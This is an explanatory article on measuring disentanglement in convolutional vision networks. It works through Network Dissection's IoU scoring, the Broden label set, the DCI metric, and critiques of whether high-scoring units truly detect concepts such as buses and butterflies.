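# Disentanglement as a measure of how clearly a neural network's units represent visual concepts

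## What does it mean for a visual concept to be disentangled?

In research on image-recognition networks, disentanglement is the degree to which a network's individual internal variables match visual concepts that a person would recognise as distinct, such as a lamp, a wheel or a striped texture. A network is disentangled with respect to lamps and wheels if one variable responds to lamps and another to wheels, but not if both respond partly to each. This meaning is easily confused with an older, broader one in machine learning, where the word describes variables that follow the independent causes behind a set of data.

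### Units, activation maps and accuracy

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional network, the kind used in most of this work, processes the grid in stages called layers. The first layer slides a set of small filters, each a patch of weights, across the picture. At every position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative total with zero. Each filter therefore produces one number per position. Each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it.

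A unit is one channel of a layer, the output of a single filter. Its activation map is the grid of values it takes across the positions of one image. If the map is high in the top left corner and near zero everywhere else, the pattern the unit responds to is in that corner. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, a 2012 network that many of the early studies examined, has 256 units and so produces 256 maps per image. A layer's representation of the image is a single vector containing the values of all its units.

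The last layer turns the representation it receives into one score per class ("kitchen", "bedroom", "coast"), and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Accuracy is the share of test images the network answers correctly, so 8,000 right answers on 10,000 images make 80 per cent. Any arrangement of the units in earlier layers that produces the same answers has the same accuracy. In *Representation Learning*, a review of methods by which networks learn their own features, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) pointed out that a classifier has the obvious target of making few mistakes, but nobody had an equally clear target for a good representation.

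### One unit per concept, or several

Suppose a layer has three units and must tell three concepts apart. Here are two ways to code the concepts, where 1 means a unit responds and 0 means it doesn't.

| Image shows | Clean code (units 1, 2, 3) | Mixed code (units 1, 2, 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a lamp | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| a wheel | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| stripes | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

The clean code is one-hot, meaning each concept has its own unit. The mixed code is distributed, so each concept activates several units and each unit responds to several concepts. Researchers call a unit monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Unit 1 is monosemantic in the clean code, where it responds to lamps, and polysemantic in the mixed code, where it responds to lamps and stripes.

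The mixed code loses no information. Adding units 1 and 2, subtracting unit 3, and halving the result gives 1 for the lamp and 0 for the wheel and the stripes. Similar sums recover the other two concepts. The next layer of a network computes weighted sums anyway, so it can use the mixed code as easily as the clean one. But a person looking at unit 1 on its own would find it much harder to interpret in the mixed code.

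There is a good reason for networks to learn distributed codes, which Bengio and colleagues give as a counting argument. With one-hot coding, the number of cases a layer can distinguish grows in step with the number of units. With distributed coding it can grow exponentially, so three on/off units can tell apart up to eight cases instead of three. (A later hypothesis, superposition, explains polysemantic units by a shortage of this kind: the network has more features to store than it has units.)

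The contrast is a little less sharp than the table suggests. A strict one-hot code has exactly one unit on at a time, but a photograph can contain both a lamp and a wheel. The natural clean code for that photograph is 1, 1, 0, which still gives each concept its own unit but isn't one-hot. It even counts as distributed under the definition Bengio and colleagues use, in which a code is distributed if its elements can vary independently. They wanted representations that are both distributed and disentangled. So having several units on together does no harm by itself, and the mixed code is hard for a person to read because "lamps and stripes" is not a category anyone uses.

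### People as the standard

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) sets out to measure disentanglement in trained networks. Its introduction describes a disentangled representation in general terms, as one whose variables line up with a meaningful factorisation of the underlying problem. For its measurements, however, the paper uses human-labelled concepts, because it says that whether a representation counts as disentangled depends on when people perceive a concept as "mixed up". It defines interpretability as alignment with these concepts, and compares each unit's activation map with the image regions that carry their labels. A layer's score is the number of distinct concepts that its units match.

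A unit that responds to either lamps or stripes counts as mixing two concepts because people have separate words for lamps and stripes and no use for a word that covers both. The regions of a photo collection that show either one form a definite set, which a unit could pick out without error, and nothing in the pixels marks that set as two things instead of one.

Because people are the standard, a unit that follows a regularity nobody has named will score nothing, even if that regularity helps the network a great deal. A unit will also score nothing if what it follows has a name but is missing from the labelled set. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own set, in which every class corresponds to an English word. A low score can therefore mean either that the unit mixes concepts or that the set has no label for what the unit follows, and the score alone isn't enough to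 distinguish the two.

The definition also applies to each unit separately. In the mixed code above, none of the three units meets it, even though a simple sum of them detects lamps perfectly. Bau and colleagues expected the inner layers of real networks to be partly distributed, and they cite earlier work in which a concept often aligned with a combination of several units. They still scored single units because, if a network has separated its concepts, you can read them directly from the units, whereas with a mixed code you first have to find the right combination. They also state that the score doesn't measure discriminative power, their term for how well a representation supports classification.

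### Independent causes as the standard

The other tradition judges disentanglement against the factors that produced the data. Bengio and colleagues describe an image as the joint result of light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of surfaces. These factors interact, so a shadow falling across a table can look like the edge of an object that isn't there. A representation that disentangles the factors of variation would represent the light separately from the shape. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from invariance, in which a feature ignores some kind of change, such as a change in lighting, and so discards information. Since it is hard to know in advance which information a later task will need, they recommend separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as possible.

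In factor disentanglement, each variable follows one independent cause of variation. The definition doesn't involve people, though researchers hope they will benefit. Most of the work concerns generative models, which learn to produce images as well as encode them. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the leading methods were largely variants of the variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of variables and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. The variants constrain the encoder further, to push each factor into a few variables of its own.

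Several scores measure how well this works. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) introduced a common one called DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It was meant to replace the "subjective visual evaluation by a human arbiter" that was then normal practice. That aim is close to the opposite of what Bau and colleagues were doing a year earlier.

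The disentanglement part works like this. Take a code with variables $c_1, c_2, \dots$ and data with $K$ known factors $z_1, \dots, z_K$. For each factor, train a regressor that predicts it from the whole code. Then record how much each variable contributed to each prediction, and write $R_{ij}$ for the importance of variable $i$ in predicting factor $j$. Divide each variable's importances by their total, so that they add up to 1:

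$$P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_{ik}}$$

The score of variable $i$ is one minus the entropy of these shares, with logarithms to base $K$:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}$$

A variable's score $D_i$ is 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The code's overall score $D$ is the average of the $D_i$, weighted by each variable's share of total importance, so dead variables hardly affect it.

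Suppose the factors are the colour and size of an object, which vary independently and over equally wide ranges, and the code has two variables. If $c_1$ is the colour and $c_2$ the size, the shares are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $D = 1$. Now let $c_1$ be colour plus size and $c_2$ colour minus size. A linear regressor still recovers both factors exactly, because colour is half the sum of the variables and size is half their difference. But every weight has the same magnitude, so both variables have shares (½, ½), and $D = 0$. The lamp-and-stripes table shows the same pattern with concepts instead of causes. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of code to illustrate that linear mixing can give the worst possible disentanglement score while leaving prediction perfect.

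In-between cases are harder to interpret. A variable with shares (0.9, 0.1) scores only 0.53, which seems low for a variable that is nine-tenths about colour. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticises the entropy term for roughly this reason. It argues that a variable should score high if it reflects one factor well and the others equally poorly, and it constructs such a case where DCI is 0.6.

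A DCI score also depends on the regressor used to read the code. Eastwood and Williams tested their score on 200,000 computer-rendered pictures of a teapot, varying the two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. With linear regressors, a standard variational autoencoder scored 0.67 for disentanglement. With random forests, which can follow curved relations, the same code scored 0.86. Scores from different regressors therefore shouldn't be compared.

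The method requires the true value of every factor for every image, because each regressor is trained to predict those values. Eastwood and Williams had them for the teapots because they drew the values at random and passed them to the renderer. Nobody has such values for a photograph of a kitchen. Eastwood and Williams also accept that $D$ is not valid, even for synthetic data, when the images depend on a linear combination of factors whose joint distribution looks the same from every direction. In that case, no method can recover the factors except up to an arbitrary rotation.

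*Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) explains why scores for factor disentanglement work poorly when human labels replace the missing factors. These scores generally treat any dependence between variables as a fault, and some also require a way to generate new images from chosen factor values. But concepts in real photographs tend to occur together. The labels in a widely used set of bird photographs, for example, are strongly correlated, and a representation that faithfully reproduced those correlations would score lower for it. This seems like a decisive reason not to apply such scores unchanged to networks trained on photographs.

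### Variables that a person can name

The two standards can differ, because the independent causes of an image need not be the concepts people use. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes a machine that turns an image into variables and a person who turns the same image into named concepts. The causes that produced the image are a third list, which need not match either of the other two. On this account, a representation is interpretable to the person if the person's names can be transferred to the machine's variables without a change of meaning.

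Marconato and colleagues describe the transfer as a game with knobs. Each knob controls one concept, such as an object's colour. A person turns the colour knob, watches the machine's variables, and gives the name "colour" to the variable that changes. For this to work, a variable must stay the same when the person turns any knob other than its own, a condition they prove is equivalent to factor disentanglement. They also require that, on average, the variable always rises or always falls as its own knob turns in one direction. They call a representation that meets both conditions "aligned".

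A variable can depend on a single factor without changing in an orderly way as that factor changes. Suppose a variable depends only on the size of an object, but takes the values 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 as the object grows through five sizes. It is perfectly disentangled in the factor sense, and a random forest could learn the scrambled order and give it a DCI score of 1. Marconato and colleagues therefore accept the linear version of DCI as a possible measure of alignment, because a linear regressor can predict well only if the relation is orderly. However, linear DCI can give a low score to a variable that rises steadily with the factor but follows a curve.

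A disentangled variable can also mean nothing to a person for the more basic reason that it follows a cause the person has no concept of. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an apple that looks ripe. Its look comes from biological processes that most people couldn't describe, so a variable that followed one of them exactly would be useless to those people as an explanation. Everybody understands "redness", although it isn't one of the causes. Colour blindness is a simpler case, in which a difference in wavelength shapes the image but a particular observer can't see it.

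If this is right, then Bau and colleagues were correct to bring people into the definition, and a score that only checks variables against causes can't replace theirs. But *Network Dissection* also simplifies by using the labelled set to stand in for the person, as if everyone had the same vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues point out that a doctor may find the word "intraepithelial" essential while a patient finds it gibberish, and that labels from a general-purpose collection may not match what a given expert means by a familiar word. English words for everyday things are a reasonable stand-in for the vocabulary of most people looking at kitchens and street scenes, but would be a poor one for that of a pathologist looking at tissue.

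Marconato and colleagues are more permissive about single units and allow a block of variables to share a block of concepts, provided that the concepts belong together and a person can understand how they combine. For example, two variables may jointly give an object's position in polar coordinates, even though neither is its horizontal or vertical position, but a block may not blend the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky. A count of single units that match single concepts would include neither block.

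## How does Network Dissection measure a unit's disentanglement?

Network Dissection treats each unit as if it outlines one concept in photographs, and scores the unit by how well its outlines overlap with the outlines people drew. The procedure grew out of an earlier study in which people looked at the images that activated each unit most and wrote down what the images had in common.

### Naming units by hand

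*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two networks with the same AlexNet-style design. One learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 object categories. The other learned to recognise scenes, such as offices and streets, from the 2.4 million photographs in the Places collection. The researchers wanted to know whether some of the scene network's units had come to respond to objects, even though it was trained without object labels.

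"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" first measured how large an image region each unit responds to. The test covered a patch 11 pixels square, ran the network again, and recorded how much the unit's value changed, repeating this at about 5,000 positions per image. At the end of the scene network's convolutional layers, the region averaged 72 pixels across, although the architecture would allow 195. The paper then used these regions to cut images down to the part that had activated the unit.

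For each unit, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cut down in this way. Each worker described what the images shared in a word or short phrase, marked the images that didn't fit, and assigned the concept to one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. To catch careless work, the researchers added three images that the unit responded to very negatively, and workers couldn't submit the task until they had marked these as misfits. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the worker's phrase. About 60 per cent of the units in each layer had a precision above 75 per cent, and the researchers used only those to compare the kinds of concept found in each layer.

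Of the 256 units at the end of the scene network's convolutional layers, 141 detected objects, including 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for different types of lamp. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most informative object for recognising a type of scene. So the network seems to have developed units for the objects that helped it recognise scenes.

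Zhou and colleagues also compared some units with 8,220 photographs in which people had outlined the objects. To do so, they had to translate the workers' phrases into the photographs' category names by hand. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU), which Network Dissection later adopted as its score.

This approach takes a lot of human labour. AlexNet's five convolutional layers have more than 1,300 units between them, so even with one worker per unit, people would have to look at about 80,000 images in total to cover one small network. ResNet, which came a few years later, has over 100 convolutional layers. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) give this labour as their reason for automating the process. Free phrases are also hard to compare,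 since one worker may write "lamp" where another writes "light", and counting distinct concepts requires a fixed vocabulary.

### A fixed set of labelled photographs

For Network Dissection, people label a collection of photographs once, without reference to any network. A program can then compare every unit of any convolutional network with those labels. The collection is called Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. In a conference talk on the method, Bau and colleagues said it contains 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. They merged five existing collections, which together cover scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials and textures, and added colours themselves.

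| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | outlined pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | outlined pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | outlined pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | individual pixels |

A program labels the colours by giving each pixel the most likely of eleven common English colour names, so nearly every image has colour labels.

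The figures for the six categories add up to 1,376 instead of 1,197, probably because some words occur in more than one category. The code that Bau and colleagues released gives each label one primary category, the one in which it covers the most.

A pixel can have several labels at once. In Bau and colleagues' example, a black pixel that one of the source collections labels "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. Merging the labels drops distinctions of position, such as "left" and "front", and joins synonyms, except for 29 that are too general, so that a car doesn't become a "machine". A concept must appear in at least ten images to be included.

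### From an activation map to a mask

Network Dissection runs one forward pass of the network on every Broden image and stores each unit's activation map. This requires no gradients or further training. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, each map has 13 by 13 positions, so each unit produces about 10.7 million values across the dataset.

The next step decides which of these values count as a response. For unit $k$, the program finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5 per cent of the unit's values exceed:

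$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Here $a_k$ is the unit's value at any position in any image. For a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer, about 53,000 values exceed the threshold, fewer than one per image on average. Each unit has its own threshold because some units produce much larger values than others, and a shared threshold would mark half the picture for one unit and nothing for another.

An activation map is much coarser than the labels. AlexNet takes images 227 pixels wide, and each row of the map has 13 positions, so each position stands for about 17 pixels. The program enlarges the map to the size of the label image by bilinear interpolation, which gives each new pixel a weighted average of the nearest values. It places each original value at the centre of the unit's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect that value. Pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$ form the unit's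 mask, $M_k(\mathbf{x})$, for image $\mathbf{x}$. Because the threshold is chosen before interpolation, the unit's masks cover roughly, not exactly, 0.5 per cent of all pixels.

Because the activation map is coarse, every unit locates concepts less accurately. A unit might respond every time a lamp post appears but mark a region several times wider than the post.

### The overlap score

The program then compares the unit's masks with the labelled regions of every concept. If $L_c(\mathbf{x})$ is the set of pixels in image $\mathbf{x}$ that have the label $c$, the score of unit $k$ for concept $c$ is

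$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

where the bars mean the number of pixels in a set. The top line adds up the pixels that the mask and the label share, and the bottom line adds up the pixels that belong to either. A perfect match gives 1, and no overlap gives 0.

Network Dissection sums the numerator and denominator over all the images before dividing, so the score describes the unit across the whole collection and is not an average of scores for single images. If the unit responds to something in a photograph without any lamps, those pixels increase the denominator and lower the unit's score for "lamp".

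Suppose the collection has 1,000,000 pixels and the unit marks 5,000 of them, the 0.5 per cent that the threshold allows. Lamps cover 12,000 pixels, 2,000 of which the unit also marks. Together the two regions cover 5,000 + 12,000 − 2,000 = 15,000 pixels, so the IoU is 2,000/15,000, or about 0.13.

In this example, 40 per cent of the area the unit marks is lamp, and the unit marks one sixth of the lamp pixels. Its score is typical, though these figures may seem low for a lamp detector. In their talk, Bau and colleagues showed AlexNet units with scores of 0.13 for "car", 0.15 for "road", and 0.13 and 0.11 for "mountain".

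The actual sums leave out some images because the source collections have different kinds of label. A photograph from the texture collection, for example, may contain a lamp that nobody outlined. To avoid penalising a unit for responding to that lamp, the program scores a concept only on images that have at least one label from the same category. For "lamp", that means images with at least one labelled object. An unlabelled lamp next to a labelled chair still counts against a lamp unit. Bau and colleagues also tried ignoring pixels without a label in the category, but according to a comment in their code, this didn't work well.

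### From overlap scores to a count

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04, which is a very low threshold by the standards of image segmentation. In the example, the unit would reach it with 654 shared pixels, or 13 per cent of the pixels it marks.

An IoU of 0.04 is still well above chance. If a unit marked 5,000 pixels at random, about 60 would fall on lamps, for an IoU of 0.0035. Even for a concept that covered the whole collection, a random unit would have an expected score of only 0.005. A unit that scores above 0.04 is therefore statistically associated with the concept, although most of its response may lie outside it. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but leaves the networks' ranking stable, so the exact value matters more for claims about a particular unit than for comparisons between networks.

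If a unit passes for several concepts, the program keeps only the label with the highest IoU, which is a weakness in a measure of disentanglement. Suppose a unit marks 5,000 pixels, of which 2,600 are lamp and 2,400 are wheel, and each concept covers 12,000 pixels. Its IoU is 0.18 for lamps and 0.16 for wheels. It is counted as a lamp detector, with a higher score than the unit in the first example, even though it mixes two concepts, which the definition is meant to exclude. An IoU above 0.5 would rule this out, because more than half the marked pixels would then belong to one concept, but the scores in the talk mostly lie between 0.11 and 0.17. Bau and colleagues picture a unit that responds to both horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets, and describe such units as generalising over concepts.

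In the last step, the program scores the layer by counting the different labels among all units that passed. This score is the number of unique detectors, so six lamp detectors add only one to it. In the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on Places, Bau and colleagues found 81 object detectors among the 256 units, for 40 distinct objects. In their longer paper, Zhou and colleagues prefer the unique count to the total because it better reflects the diversity of the concepts a network has learned.

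The procedure is fast enough to use routinely. *NetDissect Lite*, a later and faster version of the code from the same group, CSAILVision, takes about 20 minutes for a small ResNet and two hours for DenseNet-161, a much deeper network. Its results differ slightly from the original's because it enlarges the maps more simply.

### What the fixed threshold does to the score

Every unit marks about the same share of pixels, whatever it responds to, but concepts vary enormously in size. This puts a ceiling on the score. Let $\tau$ be the share of pixels the unit marks and $f$ the share the concept covers. The overlap is largest when the smaller region lies entirely inside the larger one, so

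$$\text{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{\min(\tau, f)}{\max(\tau, f)}$$

If a concept covers 50,000 of the million pixels, the IoU is only 5,000/50,000 = 0.10 even when all of the unit's 5,000 marked pixels lie inside it. For lamps, which cover 12,000 pixels, the maximum IoU is 0.42. Only a concept that covers exactly 0.5 per cent of the pixels can reach an IoU of 1.

The ceiling also means that some concepts can never have a detector. A concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent of the pixels can't reach 0.04, and neither can one that covers less than 0.02 per cent, because nearly all of the 5,000 marked pixels must then lie outside it. Counting only images with the right kind of label makes these limits less strict. Suppose the texture photographs make up a tenth of the collection, and a unit for stripes has 4,000 of its 5,000 marked pixels there. Within those photographs it marks 4 per cent of the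 area instead of 0.5, and its ceiling for a large concept rises accordingly. This makes little difference for colours, since almost every image has colour labels.

Bau and colleagues describe the IoU as an objective score that is comparable across networks. That seems fair for a single concept, because "lamp" has the same size for every network, but scores for different concepts aren't comparable. A score of 0.10 for a very large concept can mean that the unit never responds to anything else, while 0.10 for lamps means that most of its response lies elsewhere. The low cut-off therefore makes more sense, since a strict one would exclude all the larger concepts, however selectively units responded to them.

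A looser threshold would raise the maximum possible score for large concepts, but it would also change the labels. In their longer paper, Zhou and colleagues varied the marked share from 0.25 to 4 per cent. They found fewer object detectors below 0.5 per cent, while above it more and more units received general labels, such as colours, textures and large regions. One unit responded most strongly to paintings and another to horses, but with a loose threshold the best label for both was "brown".

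Invented numbers for the horse unit show how this can happen. Let horses cover 12,000 pixels and brown 100,000.

| | Unit marks 5,000 pixels | Unit marks 40,000 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared with "horse" | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| IoU for "horse" | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Shared with "brown" | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| IoU for "brown" | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Both columns describe the same unit. It responds most strongly to horses and more weakly to brown things in general, so both labels are correct for some range of its values. Zhou and colleagues chose the tight threshold to find out which specific concepts a unit is selective for. As a result, a label describes only the top half per cent of a unit's values. The next layer also receives the weaker values, so a unit with a precise label may still pass on a good deal of information about other things.

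### The check with crowd workers

An IoU score measures how much a unit's mask overlaps with a labelled region, but a person who looks at the unit's images might not describe them with that label. Bau and colleagues tested whether people's descriptions matched the labels in all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places.

In the version of the protocol that Zhou and colleagues give in the longer paper, three people had independently written a short phrase for each unit, with a confidence rating. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the one with the highest confidence rating if nobody agreed. Other workers then judged whether the phrase was valid, and only units with a validated phrase counted as interpretable. For these units, another group of raters saw 15 images with the strongest regions highlighted and answered yes or no to whether a given word or phrase described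 most of those regions. The phrases came from either people or Network Dissection, in random order, and the raters didn't know which.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases accepted | Network Dissection's labels accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

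The method does best in the fifth layer, where Bau and colleagues call its labels comparable to those of human annotators, though a gap of 20 percentage points is rather large for that description. It fails for most units in the first layer. They attribute this to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures can describe only a minority of the units there.

Both percentages cover only the interpretable units. In the fifth layer, 71 per cent of 194 units is about 138, or 54 per cent of the whole layer. In the first, 37 per cent of 57 units is about 21, or 22 per cent of the layer. These conversions are approximate because the longer paper describes the same figures as average shares of positive votes. The other 62 units in the fifth layer were excluded because they had no validated human phrase, so the test couldn't reveal whether Network Dissection gave any of them confident labels. Labelling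 a unit in which people find no concept is a mistake that would inflate a layer's score.

The selection also favors the human phrases. Units were included because raters had already accepted their human phrases once, which partly explains the high rate of acceptance the second time. The method's labels were not selected this way, so the true gap between people and the program may be smaller than 20 points.

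It is also unclear whether the raters saw only labels above the IoU cut-off of 0.04. The longer paper sorts all 194 interpretable units into categories, 114 of them as objects, whereas the talk reports only 81 object detectors above the cut-off in the fifth layer of a similar network. If the raters also judged labels below the cut-off, the labels that contribute to the layer's score are probably right more than 71 per cent of the time.

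The longer paper breaks the figures down by category, and in the fifth layer the method's labels are weakest for textures. For the 23 texture units, raters accepted 96 per cent of the human phrases but only 39 per cent of the method's labels. For the 114 object units, they accepted 90 and 75 per cent respectively. For the 21 scene units, the method did slightly better than people, with 86 per cent against 81.

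Some disagreements are about the level of description, not what the unit responds to. For one unit in the fourth layer, the person's label was "horizontal lines" and the program's was "crosswalk". For another, the person's was "windows" and the program's was "chequered". A crosswalk consists of parallel lines and a grid of windows is chequered, so it would be hard to tell from the images alone which label was right.

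### Biases that the authors list

Zhou and colleagues end their longer paper with five ways the method can mislead. One is that Broden's vocabulary is limited. For instance, it has no label for a unit that responds to the corner of a room.

A unit can also be too specific. Their example is a unit for the legs of wooden stools, for which the nearest label is "chair". Suppose chairs cover 50,000 pixels, of which 1,500 are stool legs. The unit marks 5,000 pixels, including all the stool legs but no other part of a chair. Its IoU for "chair" is 1,500/53,500, or 0.028, so it fails. The six lamp units from the 2014 study show that this kind of specialisation is common. Whether such a unit passes depends on how large its subtype is compared with the whole concept, not on how clear the unit would be to a person.

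The method also misses concepts that several units represent together, because it scores each unit separately. If a unit isn't centred in its receptive field, its enlarged map is a few pixels out of place, which matters most for small objects and thin parts.

These four biases all lower the score. The fifth can raise it, because a layer with more units has more chances to match a new concept. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, reports 774 object detectors for a ResNet trained on Places and 81 for AlexNet, but the ResNet's detectors cover only 84 different objects, and AlexNet's cover 40. One remedy, which the longer paper also uses, is to divide the number of unique detectors by the number of units. VGG, another network design, then ranks first instead of ResNet. But this ratio is also biased, because each extra unit that repeats a concept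 lowers the layer's score, even if the layer has lost none of its clear units.

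## Does a unit with a high score detect its concept?

A unit can pass Network Dissection's IoU cut-off of 0.04 even if most of the pixels it marks lie outside the concept. Suppose a unit marks 5,000 pixels, the concept covers 5,000, and the two regions share 385. The IoU is then 385/(5,000 + 5,000 − 385), just over 0.04. About 92 per cent of the pixels the unit marks are outside the concept, and the unit misses about 92 per cent of the concept.

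More generally, let $s$ be the IoU and let the concept cover $r$ times the area that the unit marks. The share of the marked area that lies on the concept is

$$p = \frac{s(1+r)}{1+s}$$

If the marked area and the concept are the same size ($r = 1$), an IoU of 0.15 means that 26 per cent of the marked area is on the concept, and an IoU of 0.25 means that 40 per cent is. Zhou and colleagues single out the bus and airplane units of ResNet and DenseNet, which score above 0.25, as especially good.

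Such scores are still well above chance, so buses are much more common where a unit labeled "bus" responds strongly than elsewhere. But to most people, "bus detector" would suggest that you could use the unit to find buses.

### A butterfly unit

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested the stronger reading in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran ImageNet's photographs through an AlexNet trained on them and kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly. They recorded the responses of 233 units in the fifth convolutional layer and 4,977 units in the next two layers, and calculated several measures of selectivity for each unit.

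One measure was precision, which they adapted from the 2014 study of scene networks: the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to a single class. Another, called CCMAS, compares the unit's mean response to a class, $\mu_A$, with its mean response to all other images, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

The measures gave very different results. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. One unit had a CCMAS of 0.94 although only 11 of its 100 most activating images came from the same class.

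Unit 1199 in the sixth layer detects only 59 of the collection's 1,241 monarch butterflies when the threshold is set at its top 60 images. Its hit rate, the share of the concept's images above the threshold, is 5 per cent. Its false-alarm rate, the share of all other images above the threshold, is almost zero. The unit looks like a monarch detector because all but one of those 60 images are monarchs, a precision of 0.98.

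That hit rate is slightly unfair, since only 60 images pass the threshold and the unit therefore can't detect more than 60 monarchs. The unit's responses to monarchs are more informative. They are spread over its whole range of values, and 72 monarchs produce no response at all. Gale and colleagues also set each unit's threshold just above its strongest response to an image outside its class. At that threshold, the best unit they found, another monarch unit, detected only 8 per cent of its class.

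A lower threshold detects more monarchs but also produces more false alarms. For unit 1199, the largest difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate at any threshold was 0.82, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99 per cent of the images above that threshold were not monarchs. They call this figure the false-alarm rate, but it is the share of the unit's responses that are wrong. The usual false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-monarch images that exceed the threshold, can't be more than 18 per cent here, because the hit rate can't be more than 100 per cent.

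Both figures are possible because monarchs are so rare in ImageNet. If the unit responded to 94 per cent of monarchs and 12 per cent of other images, it would pick out about 1,170 monarchs and 86,000 other images. The 99 per cent is therefore due in large part to the rarity of monarchs, and any unit that wasn't nearly perfect would do badly on this measure. Even so, nobody could use this unit alone to find monarchs.

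Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One reasonable standard they consider is that a detector should have some threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms. At the strict threshold, unit 1199's hits don't outnumber its misses, and at the lenient one they don't outnumber its false alarms.

### Three bus units

The butterfly units don't test Network Dissection itself, because they are in layers without activation maps, which the method can't score. For a direct test, Gale and colleagues took units that Zhou and colleagues had already labelled "bus" in two other networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They showed them 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 belonged to the school bus, trolleybus and minibus classes. These are the results for the unit with the top IoU in each network:

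| Network and training data | IoU for "bus" | Mean response to buses | Mean response to other images | Buses among top 100 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, Places | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27 |
| VGG-16, Places | 0.15 | 131.9 | 16.1 | 45 |

All three units respond more to buses on average, but none comes near the precision of 0.75 that the 2014 study required. A higher average can be a poor guide to whether a unit detects buses. If any response above zero counts as a detection, the first unit has a hit rate of 99 per cent but a false-alarm rate of 82 per cent. If only the 100 images with the strongest responses count, its hit rate is zero.

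Some of the "other" images may contain buses, since ImageNet gives each photograph one class and a street scene can have a bus in the background. This would make the units look worse than they are. But Gale and colleagues also looked at the four example pictures that the Network Dissection website gives for each unit. Across the three networks, they list 49 units that passed for "bus", and for 20 of them, none of the four pictures contained a bus.

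### Location and ranking as a defence

The Network Dissection score measures something different from what Gale and colleagues tested. Zhou and colleagues describe each unit as a solution to a segmentation task, so the score concerns where in an image the unit responds. Gale and colleagues reduced each photograph to one number and asked whether that number sorts photographs into classes. A unit could outline buses quite well and still respond more strongly to some trucks.

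This explains why the two kinds of score can differ, but it doesn't justify the label. Responding to trucks already lowers the unit's IoU, but the cut-off of 0.04 is so low that the unit can lose nearly all of the possible score this way and still keep its label.

The other half of the reply, that comparisons between networks need only a stable ranking, is stronger, because the ranking holds when the cut-off changes. Counting unique concepts also reduces the effect of poor detectors, since "bus" adds only one point to a layer's score and one good bus unit is enough to justify it.

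However, the order could be stable even if many labels were wrong, and a comparison between networks is fair only if they have similar shares of wrong labels. Among the units labelled "bus", 3 of 7 in VGG-16, 10 of 17 in the GoogLeNet trained on Places, and 7 of 25 in the one trained on ImageNet had no bus in their four website pictures. These are small numbers for one concept, but they suggest that a pass doesn't mean the same thing in every network. The reply therefore supports cautious comparisons between layers much better than it supports any particular unit's label.

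### Which scores notice a wrong label

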